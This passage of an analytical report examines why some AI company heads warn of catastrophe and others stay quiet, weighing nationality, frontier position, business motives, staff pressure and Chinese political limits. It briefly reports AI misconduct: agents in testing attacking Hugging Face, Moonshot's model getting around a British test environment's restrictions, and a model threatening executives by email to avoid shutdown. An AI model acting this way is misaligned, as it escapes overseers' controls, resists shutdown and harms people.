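| Head and company | Country | Latest class | Leads or follows | AGI a stated aim | Safety a founding purpose | Open-weight models |
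|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | United States | Warning | Leads | Yes, as "powerful AI" | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | United States | Warning | Leads | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Elon Musk, xAI | United States | Warning | Leads | Yes | Partly | A few |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | Warning | Leads | Yes | Partly | A few |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | United States | Acknowledgement | Follows | Not traced | No | A few |
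| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | United States | Acknowledgement at most | Follows closely | Yes, superintelligence | No | Some |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | United States | Dismissal | Sells chips | Not traced | No | Some |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | France | Dismissal | Follows | Yes, since May 2026 | No | Many |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Canada | Dismissal | Follows | No | No | Some |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | Japan | Borderline warning about misuse | Invests | Yes, superintelligence | No | Some, through a subsidiary |
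| Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage | South Korea | Deferral | Follows | "Self-evolving" AI | None known | Some |
| Choi Soo-yeon, Naver | South Korea | Quiet | Follows | Not traced | No | Some |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | China | Warning (2025) | Follows | Yes | None known | Many |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | China | Acknowledgement | Follows | Yes | None known | Many |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | China | Quiet | Follows | Yes | None known | Many |
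| Wu Yongming, Alibaba | China | Quiet | Follows | Yes, and superintelligence | No | Many |
| Eric Xu, Huawei | China | Deferral | Sells equipment | Not traced | No | Some |

xAI and DeepMind were arguably founded partly out of concern about AI's dangers. Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative to its rivals, and DeepMind's founders worried about those dangers early on, but both companies also had other purposes.

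Hassabis no longer quite fits the definition of a company head. In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He stays in the table because he was in charge when he signed the extinction statement and published his July essay, but he had stepped back by the time he endorsed the slowdown call. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees operations and has made no known statement on catastrophe.

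### Nationality

Nationality alone doesn't explain which company heads warn of catastrophe. Huang and Zuckerberg are American but don't. Hassabis, who is British and works in London, has warned, and so has Zhang, who is Chinese. At least seven heads of AI companies in Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea signed the extinction statement in 2023.

Aidan Gomez is another test of whether the American warnings come from a shared language, training or business culture. If they did, he would be likely to repeat them. His company, Cohere, is based in Toronto and trains language models for businesses and governments. He was a researcher at Google, where he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He speaks English to much the same investors and reporters as Altman does.

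In June 2023 Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time" and said he considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). He was more careful in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published a day after Amodei's essay. There he writes that he does not downplay the risks, and worries that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he also accuses the big laboratories of using fear as a pretext for bending competition rules.

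Two days later, he told an investment summit that the risks were real and needed a globally coordinated response, but that the solutions should come from the public and governments (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged doomsday predictions again at the ALL IN conference. He counts as dismissing the warnings because he attributes them to other motives, although he now acknowledges more danger than he did in 2023.

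His co-founder Nick Frosst is an even closer test of whether background explains who warns, because Geoffrey Hinton mentored him. Frosst says that language models will not destroy humanity and that Cohere isn't chasing AGI or a "digital god", according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*.

Nationality may still matter indirectly, by affecting which companies get started. In interviews collected in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that Americans fit every new result into a story about AGI, whereas China's leaders don't start from that conclusion. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, offers what he calls a hot take, that science fiction shaped the people building AI in the West. Either could help explain why laboratories that both want and fear superintelligence began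 in the United States, but not why Altman and Zuckerberg, who are both American, differ.

### What people at the frontier can see

Zilan Qian told the Wall Street Journal that people in American labs "may see more dangerous things" because those labs are further ahead and progressing faster. The Chinese engineers who call the danger distant implied much the same. If they are right, company heads warn because of what they see their own models do, and those whose models are less advanced have seen less to warn about.

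Open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones, at least among models that companies have released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capability. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or about 8 points on the index, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

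The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), drawing on outside data, estimates that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. Cyberattack skills matter more here because they are behind most of this year's alarming incidents. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

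These figures only approximate the gap between China and the United States, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. They also compare released models, whereas employees of a leading laboratory may see dangerous behaviour months before customers get the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. This supports Qian's case, because the gap in what people can observe is probably longer than the gap between released models.

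Even so, a few months' lag can't explain a difference of several years. When Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023, the best model was GPT-4, released two months earlier. The leading Chinese laboratories now have far more capable models. If GPT-4 was enough to justify a warning about extinction, Chinese company heads have long had enough evidence from their own models.

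Musk and Altman both warned about AI before either had a model that could hold a conversation. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in the hope of getting him to tone down his warnings. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts both episodes in his Obsolete Newsletter. Their worry came from an argument about future machines that was equally available in Paris and Beijing.

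People who work with the same models also disagree. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, can see whatever Hassabis sees. In 2023 he told the television programme 60 Minutes that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it, but he has not pressed the point as Hassabis has. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the employees' letter of July 2026, but Zuckerberg did not.

Position is better at explaining why warnings changed. Amodei was worried long before 2026, but in September he gave recent reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. Position also explains deferral fairly well, since Xu and Kim both think the problem belongs to someone further ahead. But while being behind is a reason to withhold judgement, it doesn't give Mensch or Gomez grounds for saying that the people in front are acting from other motives.

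Qian also said that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, which may matter more than her first point. A laboratory that doesn't test for dangerous behaviour won't find much of it, however advanced its models are. Outside testers can find dangers even in a model that trails the leaders. British and American government institutes found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, The Decoder reports.

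Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories regard themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security, which gives their heads another reason not to look into the danger themselves. If he is right, they may take the danger seriously and still think that solving it is someone else's job. Chorzempa also thinks Chinese laboratories are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that supports this in at least one case, showing that Liang Wenfeng is devoted to building AGI.

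Their idea of AGI may be less frightening, though. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI emerging through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion in software. She links this difference to China having many robot suppliers and few advanced chips. Someone who expects progress to depend on factories and machinery would expect more time to notice trouble. Qian's description can't apply to every Chinese laboratory, however, because Tang Jie plans for models that train themselves.

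### Business interest

Many critics say that the leading laboratories warn in order to hold back their rivals. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accused them of wanting to form a cartel, according to the investor newsletter Fat Tail Daily's *The Black Box Problem* (2026). The newsletter also mentions a Trinity College Dublin paper that lists 27 ways big AI companies influence their own regulation, including exaggerating the technology's dangers.

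Gomez supports the charge with the history of credit rating agencies. In 1975 the American financial regulator recognised three of them without publishing criteria for how others could join. The companies whose bonds the agencies graded paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez fears that approved AI evaluators would end up in the same position.

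That is a good argument against letting laboratories choose and pay their own inspectors, but it does little to show that the danger is invented. The rating agencies failed by understating risk, and if AI evaluators failed in the same way, the public would hear too few warnings.

Lovely answered the broader charge in December 2024, arguing that if talk of extinction helped big technology companies, their heads should have been promoting it the most. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and Musk was the only one of their current heads to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. When asked directly about extinction on television, Apple's Tim Cook called for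 regulation and didn't answer the question.

Lovely's evidence shows that the industry as a whole isn't behind the warnings. It does less to rule out a business motive at the four laboratories, whose interests differ from those of Apple or Nvidia. Nvidia's Huang sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose from almost any limit on AI, while Altman and Amodei might gain from rules that newer competitors couldn't afford to follow, so Huang's silence doesn't show that the laboratory heads are sincere.

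The timing of the early warnings is better evidence, because in 2015 Altman had no AI company to protect from competitors. One reader of Lovely's article objected that Altman could have stressed the danger to win money and support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety became expensive. Altman did become more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. Lovely agrees that some people may have exploited the fear, but guesses that Altman believed what he said in 2015.

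The reader's theory does not easily explain 2026, when Altman returned to strong warnings while OpenAI was looking for money, and its possible valuation fell during the autumn. He may have calculated that voluntary limits now would prevent worse ones later. Still, Lovely found that growing companies faced pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators to sound calmer, which is the opposite of what the critics describe. Amodei also published a long, hopeful essay in 2024, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer".

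#### What followers gain

Companies that trail the leading labs have reasons to reject the warnings, and critics of Altman and Amodei tend to examine those reasons less closely. Cohere offers itself to governments as an alternative to American suppliers, and it reported "huge" demand when the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 (Riehl, 2026). It is also buying the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the two together at about $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). Gomez has urged governments to concentrate their money on national champions, but a government that feared powerful AI might spend that money on inspectors instead.

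Gomez would also gain little from a slowdown among the leaders. In a June interview, Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026), he says that Cohere is not trying to compete at the frontier and that most businesses are still catching up with models a year or two old. So his customers would hardly notice if Anthropic took six months longer over its next model, but strict testing rules designed for Anthropic could cost Cohere a lot. He also says he is watching what happens to jobs, and he names dependence on a few American companies as a danger, one for which Cohere sells a remedy.

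None of this makes Gomez insincere. He already held his view of extinction in 2023, before the Aleph Alpha deal and before "sovereign AI" became such an effective sales pitch. If early statements count in Altman's favour, they should also count in Gomez's.

Business interest can explain every row in the table after the fact, so we learn little from it about what anyone believes. Amodei's warnings could be a way to shut out competitors, Huang's scorn a way to sell chips, and Son's long quietness a way to protect his shares in OpenAI. If Huang had warned of catastrophe, someone would have said he wanted rules that only Nvidia's customers could meet.

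Business interest explains the remedies company heads propose better than it explains their warnings. Most speakers favour measures that would burden their own company relatively little. Amodei wants to slow down but keep chips from China, Nadella wants auditors and open-source models, Gomez wants rules that the big laboratories don't write, and Kim wants Korea to catch up first. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a modest exception.

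### Audience and staff

A company head may also say what the public wants to hear. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Other polls have found similar differences, according to The New York Times, which reported the survey. A founder whose customers already find AI useful every day would have little reason to bring up extinction.

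However, the survey question covers every kind of risk, so an American who answers no may be thinking about her job. Public opinion could also be a result of what leaders say, rather than the cause. Americans have heard famous executives talk about the end of the world for years, while Chinese officials have promoted AI and censored posts about self-driving car crashes. Most importantly, Altman and Huang tell the same American public opposite things, so public opinion can't explain the difference between them, though it could still help explain the difference between the two countries.

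Pressure from employees varies more from company to company. Jacob Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay, and he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". When CNN asked Amodei about Coxon, Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei declined to give a probability of extinction because he thought a number would make the outcome sound like a matter of chance, when it depends on what companies and governments do.

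Coxon can hardly have been the main cause. AFP's *'Risks are serious'* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in June, and that Altman had talked about slowing down in July. Amodei himself signed the employees' letter that month. A laboratory founded because of safety attracts people who worry about AI, and they then expect their chief executive to worry too, so it is hard to say who is influencing whom.

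Staff pressure may not be enough to make an unreceptive boss speak out. Sixty-two Meta employees signed the letter, but Zuckerberg is not known to have warned about catastrophe since. No comparable letter is known from Chinese laboratories. Their heads may face less pressure from staff, or their employees may be raising the subject only in private.

### Traits that come together

Nationality explains who has warned less well than position or founding purpose does. Excluding Huang, Son and Xu, whose companies mainly supply equipment or money, leaves fourteen people. Five of them have warned, including all four leaders and one of the ten followers. If those five were chosen at random, they would include all four leaders about once in 200 tries (10 of the 2,002 possible groups). Six of the fourteen run American-owned companies, and four of those six have warned. A random choice of five would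 include at least four of the six about 6% of the time.

The chance figure for founding purpose is one in 200 (0.5%), the same as for position, because the four leading laboratories are also the four with safety among their founding purposes. No calculation on these fourteen people can distinguish between the two explanations. The figures also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The fourteen are not a random sample, and counting Meta as a leader raises the figure for position to about 2%.

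The four leaders are not independent cases either. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together, and Amodei worked there before leaving to start Anthropic. They took part in the same arguments and hired from the same small group of researchers. Three of the four warnings might not exist if one conversation in California around 2015 had gone differently.

Two cases outside the fourteen weakly suggest that a company's founding purpose matters more than its position in whether its head warns. Pichai runs a leading company that wasn't founded for the sake of AI safety, and he doesn't warn. Connor Leahy signed the extinction statement while running Conjecture, a small British company that was founded to work on AI safety and was nowhere near the frontier. But Torsten Reil of the German defence company Helsing also signed, and his company was neither founded for AI safety nor at the frontier.

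Zhang Peng is the hardest case to explain, because any rule that fits the other thirteen people fails for him. His company trails the leading companies, releases its models openly and has no known founding commitment to safety, yet he signed a call to ban superintelligence.

A laboratory's lead and its founder's fear may also share a cause, rather than being rival explanations for the warnings. Lovely thinks the founders of the leading laboratories believed early on that AI would have almost unlimited benefits and dangers. That belief would have made them start before most competitors and also made them afraid. But believing in very powerful AI isn't enough to make a company head warn about it, since Son, Wu and Yan all promise it and are mostly cheerful.

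To tell whether position or a founder's original concerns matter more, we would need to observe a lab that caught up without having been founded on safety. If position matters more, its head should begin to warn within months of seeing what Amodei has seen; otherwise, he should sound much as he did before. Meta is close enough to the frontier that it could provide this test soon, and Epoch's and AISI's estimates suggest that Zhipu and Moonshot aren't far behind.

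## How much of the Chinese quietness is left to explain

Until a Chinese laboratory catches up, the main evidence that politics stops its head from warning about catastrophe is his silence. That evidence is weaker if many people without such limits are also silent.

### What one quiet executive tells us

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the probability, before we look at his record, that political limits would stop a particular executive from warning. Let a be the share of constrained executives who are quiet, and b the share of unconstrained executives who are quiet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a quiet executive is constrained:

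P(constrained, given quiet) = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose p is 50%, so that we start with no view either way, and a is 95%. The value of b comes from the reference class.

| Reference class | b | Calculation | Chance that he is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory heads | 10% | 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.05) | 90% |
| Follower firms elsewhere | 80% | 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.40) | 54% |

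The executive was equally quiet in both rows. His quietness nearly settles the matter if we compare him with American laboratory heads, but changes our initial estimate by only four points if we compare him with followers.

Someone who starts at 80% because of what she knows about Chinese politics would end at 97% in the first case and 83% in the second. She may well be right, but in the second case almost all her confidence would come from what she already knew.

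The real value of b is uncertain. Outside the United States and China, the heads of five companies that train language models (Mistral, Cohere, Upstage, LG AI Research and Naver) have a view on record or a few traced speeches. None of them warns of catastrophe, but Mensch of Mistral and Gomez of Cohere dismiss the danger, so only three of the five are quiet in the sense used here. Setting b at that share, 60%, gives 61%. Five companies are far too few for a reliable estimate, but any value near 60% makes one man's quietness weak evidence.

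### Why silent executives don't add up

Several silent executives are not necessarily stronger evidence of constraint than one. If their silences were independent and b were 80%, each silent executive would multiply the odds of constraint by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Five would raise a 50% prior to 70%, and ten would raise it to 85%.

That multiplication is valid only if each executive would decide independently if there were no political limits. Chinese company heads face the same chip shortage, compete in the same home market and watch one another. In September, CNBC asked five of their companies to comment on the same news. A press officer at Moonshot who learns that Alibaba has declined to comment will probably decline too, whatever the government thinks.

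In the extreme case, executives in one country are either all quiet or all outspoken. Suppose they are all quiet 95% of the time under political limits and 80% of the time without them. Five silent executives then raise the probability of political limits from 50% to 54%, the same as one would, because we could predict the other four from the first. The true figure is presumably between 54% and the 70% we would get if each executive's silence were independent.

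### A common norm without a common cause

The norm explanation is also limited because company heads in Seoul and Hangzhou, even if equally quiet, may have different reasons. Choi Soo-yeon of Naver may have said nothing about catastrophe because her audiences came to hear about business. Wu Yongming of Alibaba may have had the same reason, but he may also, or instead, have not wanted to risk displeasing the authorities.

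When either a lack of desire to warn or a political limit would be enough to keep a founder quiet, comparing behaviour can't show whether the second is also present. The limit could still affect him later, because he might start wanting to warn people after his own model breaks out of a test.

Politics may also make Chinese executives less inclined to warn of catastrophe. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Chinese developers worry most about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, because a violation can endanger the business. Companies find it hard to prioritize a distant catastrophe when their survival is already at stake. If she is right, a quiet founder may not be hiding any fear, because complying with censorship has left him little attention for catastrophic risk.

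An essay on the AI boom in Asterisk, an American magazine, makes a related argument about Chinese society. It argues that repeated upheavals led people to believe only one reaction to disruption was permissible, and that outsiders mistake this learned response for enthusiasm. The essay is about a public facing job losses, and founders who grow rich from AI have simpler reasons to like it. But the argument is still relevant because people can adapt to a limit so thoroughly that they no longer notice it.

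This broader version of the constraint explanation is harder to test. A founder distracted from catastrophic risk by politics looks just like one who was never interested in it, and companies everywhere have urgent problems that crowd out distant ones.

### What remains after the comparison

The part of the American-Chinese gap that could be specific to China is O − C, the share of lab heads outside the US and China who warn of catastrophe minus the share in China who do. Eight heads in Europe, Japan and South Korea have a classed record, counting LG's two as one, and so do eight in China. Only Masayoshi Son might count as warning in the first group, while Zhang Peng of Zhipu is the only one who counts in China, because of statements he signed in 2024 and 2025.

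| How the borderline cases count | O | C | O − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's signatures count, Son's speech doesn't | 0% | 12.5% | −12.5 points |
| Son's speech counts, and only Chinese statements from 2026 do | 12.5% | 0% | +12.5 points |

All four heads of American frontier laboratories warn of catastrophe, so the Chinese share in the second row is 100 points lower than the American one. At most an eighth of that gap could be specific to China. In the first row, nothing is left to explain. One more warning on either side would move the result by 12.5 points, so we can't conclude from the table that the remainder is zero, but the table does make it unlikely that politics accounts for most of the gap.

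#### Do Chinese heads dismiss the danger less often?

Lab leaders can also talk about catastrophe by dismissing it. Mensch and Gomez, who head two of the five foreign companies above, say loudly that the talk of extinction is wrong or self-serving. As far as is known, none of the heads of the five Chinese laboratories that aim at AGI (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek) has done so. This difference may be due to chance. If the two dismissals had fallen at random among the ten heads, both would have landed outside China in 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22% of the time.

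If the quietness is real, fear of the government doesn't explain it well, because a founder who rejected the American warnings would have been agreeing with the foreign ministry. Ray Von and Renjie Guo, who run smaller businesses, did dismiss the warnings. Dagens PS quotes Von as saying that China doesn't attach much importance to them, and neither man is known to have got into trouble.

Chinese officials reject the American appeals but accept the danger. La Opinión's *Cuál es la visión de China sobre los peligros de la inteligencia* (2026) reports that the internet regulator's September framework calls for active policies to keep AI from threatening humanity's survival. A Chinese founder who declared, as Mensch did, that the idea makes no sense would be contradicting his own regulator. Guo avoided this by questioning the Americans' motives without disputing the danger itself, which the laboratory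 heads could also have done but did not.

A restriction only on warnings can't explain why the Chinese executives didn't dismiss the warnings. A general rule against commenting or ordinary corporate caution could. In August, Moonshot's model had got around the restrictions of a British test environment, which would make any company reluctant to discuss AI that escapes.

#### Are the AGI laboratories quieter than their counterparts?

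The closest foreign counterparts of these five Chinese laboratories are companies that train general models, trail the leaders and aim for AGI or something like it. Mistral, Meta and Upstage fit this description best, and none of their heads warns of catastrophe. In China, Zhang Peng has signed two warnings, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has acknowledged on stage that AI might threaten humanity. In this small sample, the heads of the Chinese laboratories are no quieter about the danger than their foreign counterparts.

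Mensch and Upstage's Kim Sung-hoon both answered the slowdown call within three weeks, but none of the five Chinese laboratory heads is known to have answered it. This is the clearest difference left to explain, and it is much narrower than the general claim that Chinese executives don't warn about catastrophe.

### Evidence for political limits

Founders are most likely to remember Jack Ma's case. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the authorities had halted what was set to be the largest share listing in history, that of Ant Group, the financial company he had founded. He then stayed out of public view for about three months. After that, any Chinese founder would think carefully before embarrassing a regulator.

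Whether a warning about AI would embarrass the Chinese state depends on its wording. A founder who asked for stricter rules would be offering officials more power, but one who said that nobody could stop a runaway system would be denying that the state could. According to The Straits Times, Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting its power, blacking out the internet and hauling in the people responsible. A company head who announced that his own model might escape would be identifying himself as one of those people. Professors don't have this problem, which could explain why they speak more freely. But this is a guess about motive, and no Chinese executive is on record as giving it as a reason for staying quiet.

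The same passage also suggests an explanation other than fear. Zeng Jinghan of the City University of Hong Kong told La Opinión that Chinese agencies have considerably more authority than their American counterparts to define acceptable development. A founder who trusts the state to shut down a dangerous system may sincerely think the problem manageable. Such a shutdown would be a national version of Mensch's off switch and would share a weakness with it, since an internet blackout in China would not stop copies of an open-weight model from running abroad.

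The other known restrictions bear less directly on talk about catastrophe. The travel ban on Manus executives was about a sale, and the reported media order to DeepSeek covers every subject. The deleted posts that The New York Times described were about crashes of self-driving cars, a product already on the road. Those deletions show that officials will suppress bad news about AI, but we would need evidence of deleted posts about extinction to conclude that they suppress that subject too.

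The concerns Chinese officials have published are mostly about risks other than extinction. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, and Lee describes his worry that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he doesn't mention human extinction. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, finds similar priorities in regulation, which is generally aimed at things like faked videos of leaders, forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen, and chatbots that make people dependent. These priorities would teach a founder to keep his chatbot away from Tiananmen, but they give him much less reason to think he must keep quiet about extinction.

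### Evidence against them

Chinese scientists talk about AI catastrophe at home. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has spoken of the "existential risks" of large language models. His example was a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects his remarks with those of many other Chinese doubters and reports no penalty for any of them.

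Most of the doubters in that collection worry about jobs, waste or hype, which are not catastrophic risks, but their remarks show that people can criticise the AI boom in public. The chief engineer of China's internet regulator called large models overhyped. In 2023 Robin Li of Baidu called the repeated development of basic models a "tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu already had a model, so the opinion suited him, but he was still a serving chief executive criticising what much of his industry was doing. In 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI.

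The most important example is Zhang Peng, whose company listed its shares in Hong Kong a few months after he signed a foreign group's call to ban superintelligence. Ma, by contrast, lost a listing after he criticised regulators. The difference fits the view that Chinese founders get into trouble for challenging officials, not for talking about dangerous AI.

The lack of known penalties doesn't rule out a threat, though, because a threat that works keeps people quiet and nobody has to be punished. Those who did speak may have had good connections or checked beforehand that they were safe, and officials can also reprimand a founder in private. These cases rule out a complete ban on the subject, but not a limit that more cautious founders imagine to be stricter than it is.

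### Observations that would separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence would help, because political limits and a shared norm should lead to different results.

| Observation | If political limits are the main cause | If a shared norm is | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person speaks at home and abroad | He warns more freely abroad | He sounds much the same in both places | A few cases |
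| Private remarks become public | He is more worried in private | He is no more worried in private | One long leak |
| Officials become friendlier to warnings | Executives soon join in | Little changes | Partly |
| Chinese models reach the frontier | The quietness continues | Warnings appear, if trailing was the reason for it | No |

#### At home and abroad

The few cases show no clear gap between what Chinese AI leaders say at home and what they say abroad. Zhang Peng signed one Chinese-hosted warning and one American one, and Yang Zhilin spoke in China about the threat to humanity. Zhang Hongjiang, an investor, gave the strongest Chinese warning of September from Singapore, but to a Chinese news service.

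The test is also weak in principle, because officials can read what a founder says in Singapore. A founder who had emigrated and had no family or business left in China would be a better test.

#### In private and in public

On 20 May 2026 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke to investors online for nearly four hours, and in July a transcript spread across the Chinese internet. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Chinese business site Huxiu, which published the text, cautions that software transcribed the recording, AI then tidied up the transcript, and the text doesn't mark who is speaking.

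According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never come up in Liang's discussion with investors, though there were plenty of chances to raise them. In answers translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, Liang said that he wanted each DeepSeek model to help build the next one faster. He expected no sudden jump to AGI, but thought progress might become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. One investor asked whether taste and intuition would still matter once AI could evolve by itself. Liang replied that AI already had both and lacked only the ability to keep learning, and neither man mentioned controlling such an AI.

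Liang was fairly unguarded about other things. ChinaTalk reports that he said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", a remark that could cause trouble with Washington. Someone who says that probably isn't weighing every word for political risk. But he was speaking to potential investors, in a funding round that Fortune (2026) puts at $7 billion, and few founders would bring up human extinction in such a pitch. The transcript is therefore modest evidence that he isn't hiding a fear of catastrophe, and it covers only one founder.

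The leak also helps explain why Liang avoids publicity. Fortune reports that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. Someone this private might give few interviews even without an order from Beijing.

However, DeepSeek has reportedly run safety tests that it hasn't published, which suggests that the company pays more attention to these risks than it says publicly. Either political caution or commercial secrecy would explain its silence.

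#### When officials change their tone

A shift in the official line would be a better test, because it would change the politics but not any company's technical position. One may have happened in July, when Xi spoke of loss of control, but none of the five lab heads is known to have taken up the subject. That is some evidence against the idea that they were only waiting for permission, although the foreign ministry's attack on the Americans two months later may have made them doubt they had it.

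The next opportunity could come from the dialogue on superintelligence that Washington announced after Xi's visit in September. If the two governments jointly called loss of control an urgent danger, and Chinese company heads began saying the same within weeks, we would have good reason to think that politics had held them back, though they might be saying it only because it had become useful.

#### When Chinese models catch up

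Chan thinks the take-off of self-improving AI looks far away to Chinese companies because they are short of computing power. If he is right, they should become more worried as it approaches. It may not be far off. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

If a Chinese laboratory caught up and its head stayed quiet, it would be hard to tell why, because Zuckerberg has not warned of catastrophe either, and he has no censor to fear. We could attribute the silence to politics only if companies such as Meta or Mistral also reached the frontier and their heads started warning while the Chinese executives did not.
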